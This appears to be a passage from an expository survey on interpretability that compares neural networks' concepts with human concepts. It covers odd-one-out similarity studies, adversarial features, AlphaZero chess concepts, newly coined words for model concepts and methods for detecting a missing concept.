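Verghese and colleagues tested hybrids on the bird photographs with 80 lists of 50 concepts, correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's additional training, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average error, but in 91.2% of the orders the error rose above its starting level at some point. A new penalty on any correction that increases the error lowered this figure to 51.4%, while accuracy on uncorrected photographs stayed at about 78%. Most of the increases were small, but users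 will rarely check all 50 concepts, and correcting only a few still doesn't guarantee a better answer.

Anyone who defends leakage gives up the claim that made these models attractive, that every answer rests on human concepts alone. They also give up the claim that everything in a representation labeled "black wings" is about black wings. The narrower claim that remains is that the concept has a known place in the model, and changing what is there should change the answer in a sensible way. If the extra information sits in separate units, the unit for "black wings" can still match its label. But in the basketball example, a single number encodes both the person's age and the team, so a user cannot correct one without changing the other.

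## Comparing a network's concepts with people's

A network can have an accurate unit for "lizard" and still relate lizards to other things differently from how people do. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) describes an image classifier in which pictures of lizards produced activations close to those of some plants and fruits, because the pictures shared textures, colors or backgrounds, whereas people group lizards with other animals. Testing one unit at a time would not reveal this difference, so researchers also compare whole systems of concepts by checking whether things that people find similar also produce similar activations.

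### The odd-one-out task

In the most common test, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The third object affects how similar the other two seem. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), tomato and milk go together as food if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks. That paper introduced a collection of these choices, which is part of a database called THINGS and has grown to 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects. According to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), 12,340 people took part.

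Researchers then look for a short list of dimensions that would explain the choices. Each object gets a weight of zero or more on each dimension, and the similarity s of two objects is the dot product of their weights. The probability that people pair objects i and j and leave out k is

p = e^(sᵢⱼ) / (e^(sᵢⱼ) + e^(sᵢₖ) + e^(sⱼₖ))

Fitting adjusts the weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible, while a constraint keeps most weights at zero. As with SAE features, people name the dimensions afterwards, by looking at the objects with the largest weights on each one.

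Researchers can apply the same test to an image network. They record its activations for three pictures, compute the dot product for each pair, and count the picture outside the most similar pair as the odd one out. They can then fit dimensions to these choices in the same way.

The table gives invented weights on two dimensions, "animal" and "green".

| Object | People: animal, green | Network: animal, green |
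|---|---|---|
| Frog | 2, 0.5 | 0.5, 2 |
| Lizard | 2, 0.5 | 0.5, 2 |
| Fire engine | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Dog | 2, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| Lime | 0, 0.5 | 0, 2 |

Among the frog, the lizard and the fire engine, the frog and lizard have a similarity of 4.25 in both columns, and the other pairs have 0. People and the network therefore each have a 97% probability of leaving out the fire engine. But among the frog, the dog and the lime, people pair the frog with the dog, while the network pairs it with the lime.

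### People and an image classifier

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, made this comparison with VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They took activations from the layer just before the output for 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects, and used them to compute the odd one out in 20 million sets of three. Fitting produced 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. The human dimensions accounted for 91% of the variation in similarity that any model could explain, given how much people's choices vary.

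Two experts judged whether each dimension was semantic (such as "food-related"), visual (such as "round" or "green"), a mixture or unclear, without knowing whether it came from people or the network. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while many more of the network's were visual or mixed. Four other networks also leaned towards visual dimensions, though the tendency was weaker in CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions.

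The instructions probably don't explain the difference, although the participants had to judge the objects and the network received whole photographs. Mahner and colleagues gave 300 sets of three to two new groups of people, telling one to focus on the object and the other on the whole image. The two groups agreed with each other about as well as the members of the object group agreed among themselves.

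Across all pairs of objects, human and network similarities had a correlation of 0.55. Some individual dimensions matched much better, with correlations of up to 0.80, but even these differed for some pictures. The network's "animal" dimension had low weights for some pictures of animals and high weights for cages and mesh. Mahner and colleagues had already examined the network's dimensions using heat maps of influential regions, pictures generated to maximize a dimension, and edits to color, shape and background. All three methods seemed to support labels such as "animal". The researchers found the mismatch only when they looked for pictures with a high weight in one system and a low weight in the other.

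To find out what drove each choice, Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and measured how much the probability of that choice changed. In the invented example, removing "animal" lowers people's probability of pairing the frog with the lizard from 97% to 39%, while removing "green" lowers it only to 96%. For the network, removing "green" has a much larger effect than removing "animal". The researchers ran this test on 10 million sets of three. Semantic dimensions mattered most for people, while visual and mixed dimensions mattered most for VGG-16. In a sizable fraction of cases, people and the network made the same choice, but different dimensions drove it.

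These results describe choices that the researchers computed from VGG-16's activations. The network itself only classifies photographs, and it may not use the same dimensions to do so.

### Models that match people better

Multimodal language models, which take both pictures and text, seem closer to people. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du and colleagues (2024) asked models the odd-one-out question directly. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the researchers fitted separate sets of 66 dimensions to the choices of people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. The models' dimensions were easy to interpret, with labels such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern", and aligned strongly with people's. The models' dimensions also aligned with activity in brain regions that respond selectively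 to faces and places. The Chinese news agency Xinhua (2025) reported that multimodal models matched human choices better than the other models in the study.

This does not contradict the result for VGG-16. Du and colleagues' models answered a question and could draw on what they had learned from human writing, whereas VGG-16 had learned only from photographs and class labels. A model's training data also affects which human concepts it matches. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people's ratings of about 4,442 words. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), which covers the same number of words, reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people well on properties such as emotion but less well on those involving the senses and movement. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5,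 and its gains were associated with its additional training on images.

Researchers can also train a model to match human similarity judgments. Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted a vision model to predict people's choices in the THINGS dataset. It reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing and a ceiling of about 66.7% set by disagreement among people. They then used this model to generate a large set of artificial judgments about other photographs, and trained several more vision models on those judgments.

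The researchers tested the models on new human judgments. When the three objects came from very different categories, the models agreed with the majority of people 36% to 57% of the time before training and 66% to 69% afterwards. People agreed with one another 62% of the time, so the trained models predicted the majority choice better than the typical person did. Training also moved the models' representations of lizards closer to those of other animals. The models improved on ordinary tasks too. Given one labeled example of each class, they classified pictures more accurately than before in 32 of 40 comparisons.

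*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that fitting a linear transformation of a network's activations to human choices substantially improved how well the network matched new human choices. This suggests that ordinary vision models already contain much of the information behind people's judgments but weight it differently than people do.

In October 2026, E, Du and colleagues tried to teach models the reasons for people's choices as well as the choices (*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*). For each set of three objects, they found the human dimension whose removal would most change the predicted choice. A language model wrote a short rationale based on that dimension, and they trained Qwen3-VL models to produce the rationale and then the choice. The table shows how often the models agreed with people on 453,642 new sets of three. The limit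 on agreement is about 68.7%.

| Model size | Immediate answer | Answer after reasoning | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| 8 billion | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| 30 billion | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

The trained models scored only 0.8 to 4.7 percentage points higher than untrained models that reasoned before answering. When the prompt named the decisive dimension, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 53.4% to 49.0%.

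The data don't fully support E and colleagues' view that the trained models learned why people choose as they do. The participants only picked objects, and the researchers inferred the reasons from dimensions fitted to everyone's choices together. A model can also learn to write a human-like rationale without using it to choose, in which case the rationale is plausible but not faithful. A better test would be to suppress the "animal" dimension inside the model and check whether its choices change where the rationale mentions animals.

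### Why similar geometry is weaker evidence

Two systems can agree perfectly about which things are similar while their units stand for different concepts. Take the weights in the table of objects and swap the two numbers for every object. Every dot product stays the same, so the similarities do too, but the first number now measures "green" instead of "animal". In general, if R is any rotation of the activation space, then

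(Rx) · (Ry) = x · y

and comparing similarities cannot distinguish the original activations from the rotated ones. A match in geometry therefore doesn't establish that any particular neuron or direction stands for a human concept. Requiring weights to be sparse and never negative narrows down the possible dimensions, but the fitted dimensions are still a summary of the choices, and nobody has shown that the network computes with them.

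A tester also needs objects that separate rival dimensions, as the frog, the dog and the lime do, and as the orange basketballs did. An overall correlation such as Mahner and colleagues' 0.55 does not show which concepts the two systems share.

The match may also depend on which task the researcher uses. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared people and models on three tasks: listing the features of things, comparing things in sets of three, and rating how similar pairs are. The conceptual structure built from the model's feature lists captured 78% to 89% of the variation in the human structures, depending on the human task. But the structure built from the model's pairwise ratings captured less than half of the variation in its structures from the other two tasks. People's answers were much more consistent across tasks. These models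 are old and newer ones may do better, but a claim that a model shares people's concepts should still rest on more than one task.

Comparisons with the brain have the same weakness because they also usually compare patterns of similarity. E and colleagues found that training made their models' activations more similar to the brain activity of four people looking at photographs. They replaced every decrease in their maps of this change with a value close to zero because they considered the decreases tiny and due to noise. The maps therefore can't show where the similarity fell.

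### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

All of these comparisons start from human choices, so they can miss concepts that only the network uses. The classic evidence that networks use patterns people cannot see comes from Ilyas and colleagues' 2019 paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a network give the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues suggested that these changes exploit patterns that do help to predict the label. Many researchers had previously treated the errors as a sign that networks are fragile.

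They tested this with pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle:

1. They took a training picture, such as one of a dog, and picked another class at random, such as "cat".
2. They changed the pixels very slightly until a trained network classified the picture as a cat. To a person it still looked like a dog.
3. They labeled the picture "cat" and did the same for the rest of the collection.
4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs.

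To a person, the labels in the new training set look random. The new network scored about 63%, but it should have scored about 10%, which is chance, if only visible properties were predictive. The researchers also changed the labels in a fixed way, so that every dog, for example, got the same wrong label. The visible properties then consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but the network still scored about 44%.

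The invisible patterns must therefore carry information about real dogs and cats, at least in photographs like these. They may depend on how people collected and compressed the photographs, so the network has not necessarily found a hidden property of cats. But if someone labels a unit "cat" after looking at the pictures that activate it most, the unit might be responding to such a pattern. A tester can check by adding an invisible cat pattern to a picture of a dog. If the "cat" unit becomes active, the label needs a qualification.

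This is direct evidence against inferring human concepts from good performance, a step in Freiesleben's "common story". It doesn't show that networks lack human concepts, because a network can use both kinds of pattern at once.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Some concepts that people do not yet use may be ones they could learn. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the researchers used both:

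1. They collected positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late in training.
2. For each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with worse ones it had considered. They looked for a direction v in activation space, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that scored the chosen continuation at least as high at every step t: v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ. Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for the better and worse continuations. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.
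3. They checked whether a concept was teachable by training an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified it and testing it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They kept only directions that they could rebuild more accurately from AlphaZero's activations on its own games than from its activations on human games. This removed another 27.1% of those left.

They also tried the method on concepts that people had already labeled. On new positions, the directions for individual pieces satisfied the constraints 99% of the time, and those for strategic themes 92%. Strengthening a strategic direction inside the network could make it better at puzzles on that theme. In the teaching test, earlier versions of AlphaZero learned more about a concept from examples of that concept than from random positions.

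Four grandmasters then took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
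| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small. The percentages correspond to 12 puzzles per test for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, so their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24. The fourth player improved by one puzzle. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, and no comparison group of grandmasters studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, so we cannot tell whether the players learned particular concepts or just became better at guessing AlphaZero's moves. The tests on earlier versions of AlphaZero did include such a comparison, so the evidence that the concepts can be taught is stronger for machines than for people.

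In one of the grandmasters' puzzles, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop. The pawn move created a weakness that could later justify giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square, and afterwards called AlphaZero's version "clever". Provoking a pawn move is an old idea, but AlphaZero used it as part of a new plan. Schut and colleagues say that the discovered concepts often combine familiar ones in ways that go against human principles. Whether such a combination is a new concept or a new use of old ones depends on how finely one divides up concepts.

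The measure of novelty is also indirect. It compares AlphaZero's activations on two sets of games, so it can show that a concept is rare in the positions strong players reach, but not that those players never think of it. The method finds only concepts that correspond to directions, and it assumes that a single concept explains each plan.

### New words and alien concepts

If a network's concepts differ from ours, labeling them with existing words may hide the difference. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that researchers should coin new words instead. Their example is a neuron OpenAI found in 2017 that tracks whether a text is positive or negative. Its name, the "sentiment neuron", encourages people to assume that it matches their own concept of sentiment. A name like "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind them that the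 two probably differ in ways nobody has worked out yet.

Hewitt and colleagues give two further reasons for looking for words. A successful word is general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative, so looking for words steers researchers away from both neuron-by-neuron detail and vague summaries. Words also combine easily. Someone who knows "house" can understand "houseboat", while a paragraph describing a house is much harder to combine with other ideas.

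Researchers added new words to the vocabulary of Gemma, a small language model. They trained only the list of numbers that represents each new word, so the model behaved exactly as before when the new words were absent. They trained one word to convey a human concept, variety among answers. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, the original model heavily favored 5 and 7. It had only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number in 100 tries, whereas random guessing would have a 69% chance in ten. With the new word in the prompt, its answers varied much more.

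The researchers also trained a word in the opposite direction. They had Gemma score its own answers, then trained the word to stand for the ones it scored highly. By its own scoring, Gemma's answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 when it was asked for an answer that was "extremely" this word, and 3.2 when it was asked for one that was "extremely not" this word. In one of the "extremely not" cases, it refused to give a recipe for tiramisu.

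The last experiment shows the proposal's limits. The new word works as a control, but people still have to read the answers to learn what it means, and they will describe what they find in ordinary words. Hewitt and colleagues accept that long descriptions in existing words may be possible but consider them too clumsy to use, which seems right for a concept that comes up often. A new word reduces the temptation to read too much into a unit, but it needs the same tests against inputs and interventions as an old one.

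New words help only if people can learn the concepts behind them. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use the term "alien concepts" for those that affect a network's computation but that people could never understand, even with good explanations and plenty of time. They conjecture that such concepts matter little, and call this the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism". In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behavior of a suitable kind of intelligence, and in its weak form they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that either form is true, and they leave others to define which intelligences are suitable and how to measure "most". They claim that interpretability research needs at least the weak form to succeed.

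The chess study gives the conjecture only slight support, because it shows at most that some of AlphaZero's concepts are learnable. Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that another network could learn quickly, so their results cannot be used to estimate what share of all AlphaZero's concepts people could understand. The discarded candidates are not evidence of alien concepts either, since many may have applied to only one position or been familiar already.

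### Detecting a missing concept

A human list of concepts may be incomplete without anyone noticing. A low completeness score can reveal that a list leaves out information. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look more specifically for a missing concept that disturbs the relations among the known ones. They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes every place by its distances from the North and South Poles. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other. But a traveler who goes down towards the Earth's center, where the distances around the globe are shorter, can get closer to both. The two known concepts then seem to contradict each other because the list lacks a third, depth.

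The method compares the directions for known concepts, taken from a concept bottleneck model, with the features of an SAE trained on the same activations. Let Z be the similarity between two known concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be their similarities to an SAE feature. The three are "frustrated" if

sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ × S₂)

Suppose the two distances have a similarity of −0.6, and an SAE feature has similarities of −0.5 and −0.8 with them. The product of the feature's two similarities is +0.40, which has the opposite sign to −0.6, so the three are frustrated. The pair's score is the largest absolute value of any such product across all SAE features.

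Parisini and colleagues compare directions using a measure that, unlike ordinary angles, gives more weight to differences that affect the network's answer, especially on inputs where the network is close to undecided. In 50 simulations, the score based on this measure was higher for a round Earth than for a flat one, while the score based on ordinary angles did not reliably differ between the two. In other artificial data, frustration made concept bottleneck models less accurate but did not make the task harder for an unrestricted network.

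The researchers then tried two real tasks. The first was detecting sarcasm in 28,000 headlines, with positive and negative sentiment as the known concepts and sentiment intensity as the hidden one. The second was telling gulls from terns, with white upperparts and a gull-like shape as the known concepts and a solid wing pattern as the hidden one. In both tasks, the frustration between the known concepts fell when they added the hidden concept to the model's list. The p-value was 0.049, only just under the usual 0.05 cut-off.

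So far, the method has detected the absence of concepts that the researchers had removed themselves, in cases they chose where the concepts were related in the required way. Nobody has yet used it to discover a concept that was missing from a real list. A high score points to an SAE feature, which someone then has to interpret to identify the missing concept.

The word "contradiction" is also a little strong. Three directions in a plane, each at 120° to the other two, have pairwise similarities of −0.5. The product of any two similarities is +0.25 while the third is negative, so the three count as frustrated, although the directions are not inconsistent. An SAE with thousands of features offers many chances to find such a case. Parisini and colleagues partly control for this by using the same SAE before and after adding the concept. Someone searching for an unknown concept could not make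 that comparison and would need another baseline, such as the scores from random directions.

### Reasons to expect convergence, and reasons not to

The best reason to expect networks to learn human concepts is that many of these concepts help with prediction. Someone who knows that a thing is an animal can predict that it eats, moves and has parents. A network that has to make many different predictions about the same world would benefit from the same category. Much of its training data also comes from people, whose words and labels already divide the world into human categories. In line with this, *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* reports that language models organize concepts in much the same way as WikiData, a large database of facts compiled by people.

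However, training rewards the use of any pattern that reduces error, whether or not a person could see, remember or explain it. The patterns Ilyas and colleagues studied were invisible to people but good enough to classify most photographs correctly. Hewitt and colleagues add that machines' concepts may begin to diverge from people's as machines improve. A system may become more like people as it catches up with them, but to surpass them it must do something they do not yet know how to do. AlphaZero is an example, though the grandmasters' progress suggests that people can close some of the gap.

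Both arguments can be right about different systems. Human concepts should be most common in networks that learn from human language and have to handle many kinds of task, and least common in those that learn a narrow task only from its results. Size alone may matter less. E and colleagues cite the 2022 study of human alignment, which found that a vision model's scale and architecture had almost no effect on how well it matched human similarity judgments, while its training data and objective had a much larger effect.
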